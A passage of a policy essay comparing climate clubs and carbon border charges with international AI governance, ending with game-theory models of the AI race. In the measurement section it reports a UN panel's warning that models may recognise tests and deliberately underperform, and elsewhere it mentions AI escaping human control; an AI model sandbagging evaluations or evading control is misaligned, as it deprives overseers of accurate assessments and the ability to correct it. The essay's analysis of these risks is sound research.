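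Still, the deduction for carbon prices paid abroad gives other governments a reason to introduce their own carbon prices. A country that taxes its steel mills' emissions keeps money that would otherwise go to Europe. In November 2026, the European Commission set detailed rules for the deduction, which explicitly include Turkey's new carbon market (Haas, 2026, *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*). Starting in January 2027, Norway and Iceland, which already belong to the EU's carbon market, will apply the charge to their own imports (Silva, 2026, *EU to extend CBAM to Norway and Iceland from 2027*).

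India has both bargained with the EU and threatened it. Their trade agreement, concluded in January 2026, has an annex on the carbon charge. If the EU relaxes the rules for anyone else, India gets the same treatment, and the two sides will discuss how to count the carbon price that India is developing, according to the responsible official quoted in The Pioneer's *India-EU pact builds safety net against carbon tax* (2026). Business Standard's *India gains wider EU steel access under FTA, but carbon levy remains* (2026) reports that India also won a larger quota for its steel but still faces the carbon charge. EconoTimes' *India’s Goyal Warns EU Steel Rules Could Spur Trade Retaliation* (2026) reports that in October India's commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, warned that the EU's steel rules could lead other countries to raise trade barriers in return.

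Russia took the matter to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which oversees world trade rules. The EU blocked Russia's first request for a panel in July 2026, but the WTO agreed to the second on 25 September (Ziegler, 2026, *Panel to review EU carbon border adjustment mechanism and emissions trading scheme*). Thailand and 17 other members reserved the right to take part as third parties (Bangkokbiznews, 2026, *‘รัสเซีย’เปิดศึกกติกาคาร์บอน‘ยุโรป ’ WTOสั่งสอบ‘CBAM–ระบบ ETS’*). Any member with a substantial trade interest can do this, so it does not mean that they support Russia.

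The charge has applied for less than a year, so it is too early to measure any effect on emissions. It has made carbon pricing a subject of trade negotiations, which the Paris Agreement did not do. It is harder to judge how far the charge has caused other countries to adopt carbon prices. India passed the law for its carbon market in December 2022, after the EU had proposed the charge but before it applied, and both India and Turkey had other reasons for wanting a carbon market.

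### The G7 club without a penalty

Germany and the G7 started the Climate Club in 2022. It has no common carbon price and no tariff on outsiders. A club like Nordhaus's would have been awkward for the G7, because the United States had no national carbon price and would have faced the penalties. The members instead work on problems such as measuring emissions from steel and cement and helping poorer countries modernise their industries.

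The club grew to 46 members after Germany recruited developing countries, according to Unger's *Climate club politics*, a 2026 review of 136 publications on climate clubs. Membership requires almost nothing of members, which makes the growth easy to explain. Unger found that no existing climate club uses tariffs, and that most of the literature analyses hypothetical clubs. Existing clubs mainly share knowledge, train officials and draw attention to neglected topics. One study in the review examined 93 climate alliances and found that concrete or numerical goals were rare.

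The United States and the EU came somewhat closer to a penalty with the steel and aluminium arrangement they began negotiating in 2021. The United States wanted tariffs on metal from high-emission producers outside the arrangement. The EU doubted this would be legal, and the two sides missed their October 2023 deadline.

This is consistent with Nordhaus's model, which predicts that a club without a penalty will achieve little. But it suggests that governments find the penalty the hardest part to accept. Because governments remove the penalty that the club depends on, the theory is of limited use unless someone can explain how to keep it.

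### Objections, and how well the replies work

Nordhaus assumes that outsiders do not retaliate. In his example, counter-tariffs could remove the American gain from taxing outsiders' goods. If they did a further $7.4 billion of damage, the United States would be better off staying out of the club. He replies that trade law should forbid retaliation against the club. He also argues that the threat is believable because foreign sellers lower their prices to keep the market, so a small tariff benefits the countries that impose it. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because retaliation would take away that benefit.

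Few countries would start a trade war with a club that makes up most of the world economy, but a club has to begin small. Suppose that each member in the ten-country example must make the full cut from the start, even if few others have joined. Joining then costs a country 40.5 more than it gains. If each member's tariff costs an outsider 4.5, nine members impose a penalty of 40.5, just enough to offset that loss. Three members impose only 13.5, so outsiders stay out and the members would rather leave. Nordhaus says there is no clear answer to how a club would get started.

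Barrett's earlier work explains why a penalty is necessary, but *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) argues that powerful trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. Barrett recommends dividing the problem into separate but linked agreements, for example on individual gases. A trade penalty limited to one kind of product, like the Montreal Protocol's bans on trade with countries outside the treaty, can be proportionate, but one that covers everything a country sells is much harder to justify.

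The flat tariff is especially hard to reconcile with trade law. WTO members must generally treat each other equally, and they have promised not to raise most tariffs above agreed limits. The EU can argue that its border charge only makes importers pay what European producers pay, and the rules contain exceptions for environmental measures. Nordhaus accepts that his tariff would not fit the current rules and wants governments to amend them. But every WTO member, including the countries the tariff would hit, must accept an amendment to the equal-treatment rule, so the club would depend on the kind of worldwide agreement it was meant to replace.

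A club could act first and defend itself at the WTO afterwards. The WTO's appeals body has not had enough judges to hear cases since December 2019, so a country that loses can often prevent a final ruling by appealing. This makes losing a case less damaging for the club, but also makes it easier for other countries to retaliate without the WTO's permission.

Developing countries object that they would pay for a problem that richer countries mostly caused. At COP30, several criticised the EU for imposing its carbon price on their exports without their agreement, according to the Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report's chapter *The EU’s Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026). The same chapter argues that some exporters could gain an advantage in Europe, especially where renewable electricity is cheap. But gaining that advantage takes investment, and the countries that most need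 new factories often pay the highest interest on loans.

Nordhaus would exempt countries below a certain income and expect them to join once they reached the middle-income group. The exemption would protect the poorest countries but not South Africa, which depends heavily on coal and often loses in the model whether it joins or stays out. India gains in every version of the model because warming harms it so much. Its government still opposes the European charge, and showing that India benefits on balance is unlikely to change its mind while Europe sets the terms and keeps the money. Returning the revenue to poorer exporters would meet part of the objection but would reduce support among European finance ministries.

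Penalised countries might also form a club of their own. Nordhaus lets groups of countries leave together, so his results already allow for outsiders who keep trading freely with one another. But he assumes only one club. With 15 regions, a single club has 32,768 possible memberships. If several clubs can form, there are about a trillion possible arrangements, which was too many to compute. The model therefore doesn't cover the case where China, India and Russia set up a bloc with a lower carbon price and tariffs against the first club.

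Two groups could avoid a trade war by recognising each other's carbon prices, and the carbon-market coalition that includes both China and the EU could prepare for this. Recognition would keep some pressure on the group with the lower price to raise it if importers in the other group still paid the difference between the two prices. But if each group accepted the other's policies as equivalent, exporters would face no extra charge and their governments would have little reason to do more.

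## Where does the comparison between climate and AI hold, and where does it fail?

The free-rider model assumes that many countries share a problem and that nobody can stop those that do little about it from benefiting from the efforts of others. If AI differs on these points, the lessons from climate about the size of agreements may not apply to AI, even if the two problems look similar in other ways.

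### Who suffers and who has a say

The worst AI dangers cross borders, as warming does. A virus designed with an AI model would spread like any other, and people almost anywhere can download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public.

Other AI harms depend heavily on where people live. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to other workers, while Danish data show almost no effect. The gap did not result from a treaty. The comparison with climate is therefore strong for engineered pandemics, cyber-attacks and loss of control, but weak for harms that national policy can largely prevent.

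In both fields, many of the people most exposed to harm have little influence over its causes. The UN's trade and development body counted 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. Models are also more likely to produce unsafe answers in languages with little training data. According to UNRIC's *AI explained*, developing countries often rely on AI that they cannot build, inspect, audit or adapt.

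Small states are arguably worse off in AI governance than in climate governance, where Vanuatu can at least object to a decision. All 193 UN members met in Geneva in the summer of 2026 for a dialogue on AI governance. Within about six weeks of that meeting, the heads of frontier AI companies sat with G7 leaders in Évian, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). The people in Évian had far more control over what companies build than the people in Geneva did.

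The risks from AI are spread more evenly across countries than the risks from warming. Rich countries run their banks, hospitals and power grids on software, and an AI system that escaped control would endanger the country where it started. This gives the leading AI states more reason to act for their own sake than large emitters have had.

### Lobbying and elections

The Global Climate Coalition, a group of mostly American oil, coal and car companies, campaigned against the Kyoto Protocol in the 1990s. Similarly, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a Californian AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and a year later AI investors and executives committed more than $100 million to a political group that opposes strict state rules. *Notes from the other existential risk* suggests that talk of an arms race with China suits American labs that want to avoid regulation at home. Opponents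 of Kyoto also cited China when arguing against limits on American emissions.

The AI industry is more divided than the oil industry, though. Several heads of AI companies publicly warn that their own products could be catastrophic, and Anthropic supported a later California law that requires developers to publish safety plans. Oil executives rarely did anything comparable. Lobbying is a similarity between climate and AI, but it makes limits harder to pass in both coalitions and worldwide agreements.

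Elections have also disrupted both fields. President Trump took the United States out of the Paris Agreement and, on the first day of his second term, revoked President Biden's order requiring developers of the largest AI models to share safety test results with the government. Voters may not push for measures against the risks that worry experts most. *Notes from the other existential risk* cites a survey by Anthropic in which 64% of respondents were concerned about job losses and 27% about AI that acts against human intentions, the lowest share for any concern.

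An American reversal would probably do more damage to an AI agreement than to a climate agreement. The Paris Agreement survived two American departures because most emissions come from elsewhere. Most of the world's large-scale compute is in the United States, so an AI agreement without American participation would cover little of the activity it was meant to limit.

### Acting before proof, and living with early choices

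Governments adopted the climate convention in 1992, three years before the IPCC concluded that the evidence suggested a discernible human influence on the climate. The United Nations panel on AI describes a similar "evidence dilemma", where proof of a danger may arrive too late to be useful. *The AI Risk Spectrum* adds that nobody can learn from a catastrophe that humanity does not recover from, so precautions have to come first.

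The comparison holds firmly on the need to act before there is proof of harm. Emissions kept rising even after climate change was proven. Waiting for certainty about AI's risks would lose time, and certainty might not resolve the political disagreements anyway. If some governments need less proof than others, they could begin as a coalition, but that is only a weak reason to prefer a coalition to a worldwide agreement.

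Early investment creates *lock-in*, meaning that past choices make later change expensive. A coal plant can run for forty years or more. According to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026), the world can emit only about 150 billion tonnes more carbon dioxide, less than four years of current emissions, if it is to limit warming to 1.5°C. Owners would have to close many plants early to stay within that limit.

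Investment in AI is also very large, with five American technology companies spending at a rate of about $650 billion a year in early 2026, according to the UN panel. But AI chips lose much of their value within several years, so they create weaker lock-in than a power station does. A published model is a closer equivalent to carbon dioxide, because nobody can recall it. The panel found that developers of open-weight models can do almost nothing to prevent misuse after release. A single release outside an agreement can affect everyone, so this form of lock-in is a reason for wide membership.

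### How many actors matter

Climate and AI differ most in how many countries matter. The emissions shares below come from the EU's emissions database, as reported in Argus Media's *Global GHG emissions reached fresh high in 2025* (2026). The AI figures come from the UN panel's report and cover the 500 largest known computing clusters and the notable models released in 2025.

| | Greenhouse gas emissions | AI compute | Notable AI models |
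|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11.1% | 75% | 59 |
| China | 29.5% | 15% | 35 |
| Rest of the world | 59.4% | 10% | 13 |

An agreement between the United States and China could cover about 90% of this compute but only 41% of emissions. Even the six largest emitters, counting the EU as one, produce 62% of the total. Small emitters together produce a significant share. ECIU's *We're only 1% of emissions* looked at 27 countries where newspapers had carried the argument that a country with about 1% of emissions need not hurry to cut them. Together, these countries emit more than 21% of the world's carbon dioxide, more than the United States and India combined.

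The supply chain for AI chips is even more concentrated. ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the leading chips, and Nvidia in the United States designs AI chips. Each company has at least 80% of its market. By contrast, no country controls a component that every coal plant needs.

The compute figures count only known clusters, by location, so they omit secret ones and don't show who rents the machines. Emissions also look more concentrated if we count producers instead of users. The Carbon Majors database traced about half of the fossil carbon dioxide released in 2023 to 36 companies. If one of them produces less oil, another can produce more, just as a rival can overtake an AI lab that pauses. An agreement has to cover nearly all the leaders in either field, but AI has far fewer of them.

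This advantage may not last. Researchers at GovAI, an AI policy institute, argue in a passage quoted in *Notes from the other existential risk* that controlling which systems people develop becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. The most advanced models may stay expensive to build, but a model with any fixed level of dangerous ability becomes cheaper to build over time. The table therefore supports a small agreement on the most advanced models more than one on abilities that many developers will soon have.

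Private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, so they mostly decide on safeguards and release. Governments, by contrast, own several of the largest fossil fuel producers, including Saudi Aramco and Coal India. This difference is easy to overstate, because the American and Chinese governments can regulate AI companies on their own territory. Private control has more effect on what governments know, which is often only what developers choose to tell them.

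### Months against decades

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress by *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. Carbon dioxide emissions, including those from land use, grew by 0.3% a year over the past decade. At that rate they would take about 230 years to double.

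There are good reasons to doubt that the trend describes all AI work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimated task length was 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the recent acceleration is mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers.

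METR also asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This unevenness is only partly reassuring. An attacker can easily check whether a break-in worked, so AI may become good at some dangerous tasks before it becomes good at helping people oversee it.

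The estimated doubling time of 3.6 months could be badly wrong without changing the conclusion. The Kyoto Protocol took more than seven years after its adoption to enter into force. If AI time horizons doubled only every two years, they would still grow about twelvefold in that time.

Smaller groups have fewer members to persuade, so they should be able to move faster than worldwide ones, mainly when an agreement requires a lot of its members. A worldwide agreement can also be quick when it requires little. The Paris Agreement took effect less than eleven months after it was adopted, partly because its requirements were so light.

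### Tonnes and capabilities

Burning a known amount of fuel releases a predictable amount of carbon dioxide, so a researcher with a country's fuel statistics can estimate most of its emissions. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects fossil emissions of 38.2 billion tonnes this year, 0.4% less than last year. Carbon Brief gives the uncertainty range as a fall of 1.5% to a rise of 0.6%. Emissions from forests and other land are harder to count, which is probably a large part of why UNEP's total for all greenhouse gases in 2025 is about 6% higher than the EU database's.

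These errors are small compared with the cuts that governments discuss. Tonnes can also be added together, so negotiators can divide a target between countries and put a price on each tonne.

AI has no unit equivalent to a tonne of carbon dioxide. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmark scores can usually rank models but cannot show how much better one is than another. The top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months, but nobody can convert that 37-point rise into an amount of danger.

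Time horizons, which measure AI capability by how long tasks take people, were meant to provide a more natural unit. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. For these systems, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes. Extending a system's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

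The trend in time horizons is more dependable than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the differences between human testers would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

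An AI model may also interfere with its own measurement, whereas a power station emits the same gas whether or not an inspector is present. The United Nations panel warns that models may recognise a test and deliberately perform worse on it.

Outsiders also need the developer's permission to examine its work. METR could publish its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the central finding as progress at roughly twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, but readers cannot check much of the evidence behind this estimate.

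An agreement might manage with a cruder measure, such as the amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Governments can count chips and calculations, though developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Inspectors would find it harder to check such limits in a rival's data centres.

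Climate targets have not been effective despite good measurement, and a precise number can mislead. *Notes from the other existential risk* argues that many people came to see 1.5°C as a cliff edge, although scientists had described many thresholds at different temperatures. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C, campaigners had to explain that they hadn't lost. The essay argues that disputes over exactly when AI will count as "general" carry a similar risk.

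Still, AI is much harder to measure than emissions, which favours coalitions whose members trust each other enough to share test results. Rivals, who most need to check on each other, are the least likely to have that trust.

### What scientists agree on

Reviews of climate research find that at least 97% of papers or scientists taking a position agree that humans are causing warming. AI researchers, by contrast, disagree about how dangerous AI is. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers (Grace et al., 2024), 38% to 51%, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. Many others gave a much lower chance.

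AI experts agree more about the present than about the future. The members of the UN's AI panel, who come from countries including the United States, China and Russia, broadly agreed that there are no reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous AI. This is like agreeing that carbon dioxide traps heat but not on how much warming will follow. Scientists agree less about AI than about climate, but this is only a weak argument for smaller coalitions, because broad scientific agreement did not produce strong worldwide climate treaties.

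### Who gains, who can be excluded, and what could replace the danger

A country gains nothing from leading the world in emissions. It wants energy and would accept the same amount without the carbon. But a country that leads in AI may gain economic and military power over others, so one that holds back could become weaker relative to a rival that continues. *Notes from the other existential risk* adds that nobody expected fossil fuels to cure cancer, whereas people building AI are pursuing benefits of that size.

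This contrast needs some qualification. Fossil fuels powered industrialisation and modern armies, and giving them up looked very costly for most of the history of climate talks. Also, many of AI's best-documented benefits come from specialised tools, which a limit on only the most capable general-purpose models would not affect. For example, the UN panel cites AI that helped screen over 600,000 people in India for a diabetic eye disease.

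The military and economic value of leading in AI remains a firm difference from climate, so an AI coalition has to include the main competitors or offer its members some other protection. Whether this makes AI a different kind of strategic game from cutting emissions depends on what each side expects the other to do.

An AI coalition has better ways to exclude outsiders than a climate club does. A climate club has to rely on a penalty such as a tariff, but an AI coalition could withhold chips, cloud computing or access to closed models, all of which other countries want. The UN panel mentions the coercive power of withdrawing compute. This advantage lasts only while members control the supply, and it gives them no leverage over a country that can make its own chips or run a good open-weight model. Safety from a worldwide AI catastrophe is also as hard to withhold from outsiders as a stable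 climate.

Unlike dangerous AI, fossil fuels also have cheap substitutes. Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now offset about two-thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise cause, according to research reported by Carbon Brief. Even so, Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) reports that government action has essentially stalled for five years.

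Specialised tools replace only some uses of frontier AI. A cheap method for keeping powerful systems under control would be a closer equivalent to solar power, because most developers would want it for their own products. But the method would not stop people from deliberately misusing a system that obeyed them.

The lack of a substitute makes strict worldwide limits harder to agree on, but it also gives a coalition something useful to do. A few countries could pay to develop one, much as Germany and China did with solar panels.

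### How much the likenesses count

Supporters of the comparison can fairly say that only climate change offers three decades of evidence on how nearly every government behaves when a profitable activity endangers everyone. Several of the same patterns have already appeared in AI. Companies have fought limits, a new president has cancelled a predecessor's rules, and countries that build little AI have had little influence.

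Critics can reply that these patterns do not explain why climate agreements are weak. The leading explanation is free riding among many countries. That explanation applies much less when two countries have 90% of the large-scale compute and would suffer directly from an accident. Rivalry between those two countries may then be the main obstacle, and the climate comparison is much less useful for understanding it.

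The critics have the stronger argument about the size of agreements. Climate and AI are alike mostly in their politics within countries, such as why a government delays or changes its mind, but they differ mainly in how countries bargain with each other, which largely determines how many countries an agreement needs. If dangerous models become cheap enough for dozens of countries or thousands of groups to build, though, AI will look more like climate in this respect too.

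| Feature | Does AI resemble climate? | Direction | How firmly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm crosses borders | Yes, for the gravest risks | Worldwide | Firmly for those risks, weakly for others |
| Those most exposed have least say | Partly | Worldwide | Moderately |
| Industry lobbies against limits | Yes | Neither | – |
| Politics swings with elections | Yes | Neither, since AI agreements need the United States | – |
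| Action must precede certainty | Yes | Coalition | Weakly |
| Early choices are hard to reverse | Yes, mainly for published models | Worldwide | Moderately |
| Number of decisive countries | No | Coalition including the United States and China | Firmly for now |
| Private firms make the decisions | Partly | Coalition of their home states | Weakly |
| Speed | No | Coalition | Moderately |
| Ease of measurement | No | Coalition | Moderately |
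| Agreement among scientists | No | Coalition | Weakly |
| Leaders gain power over rivals | No | Coalition including the main rivals | Moderately |
| Outsiders can be excluded | Partly | Coalition | Firmly for chips, hardly at all for open-weight models |
| A cheap, safe substitute exists | No | Coalition | Moderately |

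## Is the AI race the same kind of game as cutting emissions?

A country that cuts emissions or holds back in AI gives something up while its rivals may carry on. The two problems differ in what happens to a country that carries on alone. If every other country cut its emissions, the last polluter would enjoy a safer climate and keep its cheap coal. In AI, a country that kept racing after all the others held back might gain great power over them, or might cause a disaster that it would suffer too. What kind of game the AI race is depends on which of these two outcomes a country expects.

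### The two games

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the others do, yet everyone does better if all cooperate than if all refuse (*The Tragedy of Productivity*, 2025). Economists usually model emissions as a prisoner's dilemma with many players.

The country in the earlier example, which suffers a twentieth of the world's climate damage, takes a net loss of $850 million if it spends $1 billion on cuts, however many others do the same. But if twenty such countries all make these cuts, each ends up $2 billion better off.

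The *stag hunt* takes its name from a parable by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. Each hunter should stay if they expect the others to stay, and otherwise go after a rabbit. Hunting the stag together and hunting rabbits separately are therefore both stable outcomes, though everyone prefers the stag. To hunt the stag, the hunters need *assurance*, which means good reason to believe that the others will stay. They don't need to punish anyone for leaving, because no hunter wants to leave a hunt that will succeed.

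### A worked example

Two countries, A and B, each choose whether to race for more powerful AI or hold back. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If one races alone, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. If either country races, there is a probability p of a disaster that lowers each country's payoff by 10, so each loses 10p on average.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
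| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0 − 10p, B gets 5 − 10p |
| **A races** | A gets 5 − 10p, B gets 0 − 10p | A gets 2 − 10p, B gets 2 − 10p |

If B races, A does better by racing too, because it gets 2 − 10p instead of 0 − 10p. The risk of disaster is the same either way, so it doesn't affect this choice. If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 5 − 10p by racing. Racing is better when p is below 0.2, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. When p is above 0.2, A does better by holding back if B does, which makes the game a stag hunt.

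The two games need different remedies. At p = 0.1, racing alone brings 4, so an agreement needs a penalty of more than 1 to keep each country from breaking it. At p = 0.3, racing alone brings only 2, so neither country wants to break the agreement as long as it believes the other will keep it.

If A thinks that B will hold back with probability q, A should hold back only when q is greater than 0.2/p. At p = 0.25, A must be more than 80% sure of B, but at p = 0.4 it only has to be more than 50% sure. When p is just above 0.2, a little suspicion is enough to restart the race, so *verification* (checking that does not rely on trust) matters a great deal. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, likewise argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained.

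The threshold also depends on how bad the disaster would be. If each country lost 100 instead of 10, the game would become a stag hunt at p = 0.02. People who fear human extinction can therefore regard the AI race as a stag hunt even if they think extinction is unlikely.

### When the players disagree about the danger

Now suppose A puts p at 0.1 and B puts it at 0.4. A expects 4 from racing alone and 3 from mutual restraint, so A races whatever B does. B would hold back if A did, but knows that A won't, so B races too. By B's estimate, each country then gets −2 instead of 3. A, the less worried country, determines the outcome, and B can't improve it by promising to hold back.

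B could try to raise A's estimate of the danger, for example by sharing evidence that AI systems escape control. It could also threaten A with a penalty. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and wants the United States to secure a mutual slowdown by threatening to throttle trade.

A mistaken belief about the other side can have the same effect as a real disagreement. Suppose both countries put p at 0.4, but each thinks there is a 60% chance that the other is unworried and will race regardless. Each will hold back only if it is more than 50% sure that the other will too. Since each is at most 40% sure, both race, although neither wants to.

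Each country may also trust itself more than its rival. If A thinks the probability of disaster, p, is 0.1 when A races alone but 0.4 when B does, A will race. B may believe the reverse and race for the same reason. Many AI developers hold a similar belief. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster, arguing that the risk depends on how carefully people build it. It also calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first. The belief that p depends on who is racing is reasonable, but no competitor will stop if each thinks its own p is the low one.

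### What published models find

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by RAND, an American research organisation, presents a similar model. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Two countries choose at the same time between a normal pace of development and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The country that reaches AGI first receives A, and the other receives B. At equal speeds, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c.

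Accelerating alone therefore brings an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is more than the shared cost, c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma; if it is less, the game is a stag hunt, which the RAND researchers call a coordination game. For example, if first place is worth 100, second place is worth 40 and the slower country has a 20% chance of winning, the gain is 0.3 × 60 = 18, so a careful pace is stable if the shared cost is above 18. The model assumes that someone will certainly build AGI, so it covers an agreement to proceed carefully but not an agreement to stop.

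In a second version, the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives, and earn smaller returns from AI in the meantime. Each can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does. This threat works best if AGI is probably many rounds away and careful development brings higher returns than racing until then. It weakens as AGI gets closer, because there may be no later round in which to carry it out. *why i think pause is impossible 1*, a 2026 blog post, argues against any coordinated pause on these grounds, since the first superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) could end the game forever. Losing this threat is a serious problem in a prisoner's dilemma, but it matters less in a stag hunt, where a country that trusts its rival has no wish to cheat.

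Abraham and colleagues conclude that countries can cooperate only if they agree that the risks exceed the benefits of being first and can verify that the other side is keeping its promise. They assume that countries agree about the risks and benefits, and list this assumption as a limitation. It is a large limitation, because the worked example shows that one unworried country can be enough to cause a race.

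Martin and Kelly's *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026), published in the online law and security policy journal Just Security, argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In the worked example, this holds only if both countries put p above 0.2 and each trusts the other to hold back. Their second article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), argues that outsiders can verify and audit limits on how companies develop and release frontier AI. If they can, verification could help the two countries trust each other, but it wouldn't persuade a government that the danger is large.

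Others have also described the race as a stag hunt. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, point to the gains from trade and from avoiding dangerous misunderstandings. Those gains make cooperation valuable, but cooperation is valuable in a prisoner's dilemma too. The race is a stag hunt only if each country would rather cooperate than race while the others hold back. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, address this more directly, arguing that superintelligence is so dangerous that each state should prefer mutual restraint even to racing alone.

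Real competitors are also unequal, unlike the two countries in the example. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a leader and a laggard, with a 15% risk of catastrophe for a country that races. Both pause if a catastrophe would do enough harm, and both race if the harm would be small enough. Between these extremes, the game can be a stag hunt, or the leader may pause while the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found a similar pattern in an experimental game. When the risk in that game was below about 13%, the players did better if both raced than if both held back, so they faced no dilemma.

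Roussel and colleagues find that the incentive to race is strongest when the two states are nearly level. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, argues that a closer race makes a truce more sensible, because cooperation can preserve the existing balance of power. These claims could both be true. A truce between equals may be the most valuable kind and also the hardest to keep, since speeding up slightly could decide who wins.

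### The case for a lasting dilemma

*Why AGI is not like climate change*, an essay from July 2025, argues that climate change starts as a prisoner's dilemma and becomes a stag hunt. Countries meet repeatedly, so they can punish those that cheat, and visible damage makes a stable climate more valuable than the savings from polluting. The essay argues that AGI will not go through the same change, because capability does not run out as fish stocks do, the first winner may end the contest, and rivals can't easily see each other's progress or safety failures. It concludes that the dilemma is permanent, since the best outcome for each player is still to race while the others hold back.

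The climate half of this argument is doubtful. Greater damage makes every tonne of emissions more harmful, but a country still receives only its own share of the benefit from cutting. In the example of twenty countries, cuts costing $1 billion would have to prevent more than $20 billion of damage before the country making them gained. It would then cut emissions whatever the others did, so the game still would not be a stag hunt. It would become one only if a country's cuts were more worthwhile when others cut too, for example because of a club's tariff or a technology that gets cheaper as more countries buy it.

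Two economic models reach similar conclusions about AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) assumes that each country values its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. That calculation leaves out the danger of losing control, so a country that pauses alone always loses. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes disaster, but finds that the amount of damage does not affect when a country deploys AGI, because waiting does not make a disaster less likely. This matches the right-hand column of the table, where the rival is racing and 10p appears in both of A's options, but not the left-hand column, where A can avoid the danger by holding back.

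The two camps differ on one assumption, whether a country that raced alone could expect to keep control of what it built. If it could, racing alone is its best outcome and the dilemma remains. If it probably couldn't, the prize is not worth having. *Why AGI is not like climate change* accepts this, but adds that the prize can drive a race even if it isn't real, as long as the people in charge believe in it.

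The technical evidence favours the stag hunt, since the UN's scientific panel found no reliable method for controlling highly autonomous AI. What governments believe is harder to know, and we can't infer it from their behaviour, because a country would race in a prisoner's dilemma and also in a stag hunt if it distrusted its rival.

### What one company's pause achieves

In the worked example, a country that holds back alone gives up 2 and prevents nothing, because p is the same whether one country races or both do. In reality, one side's restraint may reduce the danger. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose shared danger depends on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. A leader that pauses lowers the danger until its rival catches up. At low risk, both firms race. At intermediate risk, racing and restraint are both stable,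 and at high risk only restraint is. If firms can hide their newest systems for a time, restraint is harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before the other responds.

Anthropic provided a small real test when it delayed training its next model, as Lotz (2026) reported on 30 November 2026 in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. According to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the delay is six weeks or more, from November to January. It applies to pretraining, the first main stage of building a model. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how well it follows its developers' intentions) and to protect its trained parameters from theft.

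The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is so small largely because Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks.

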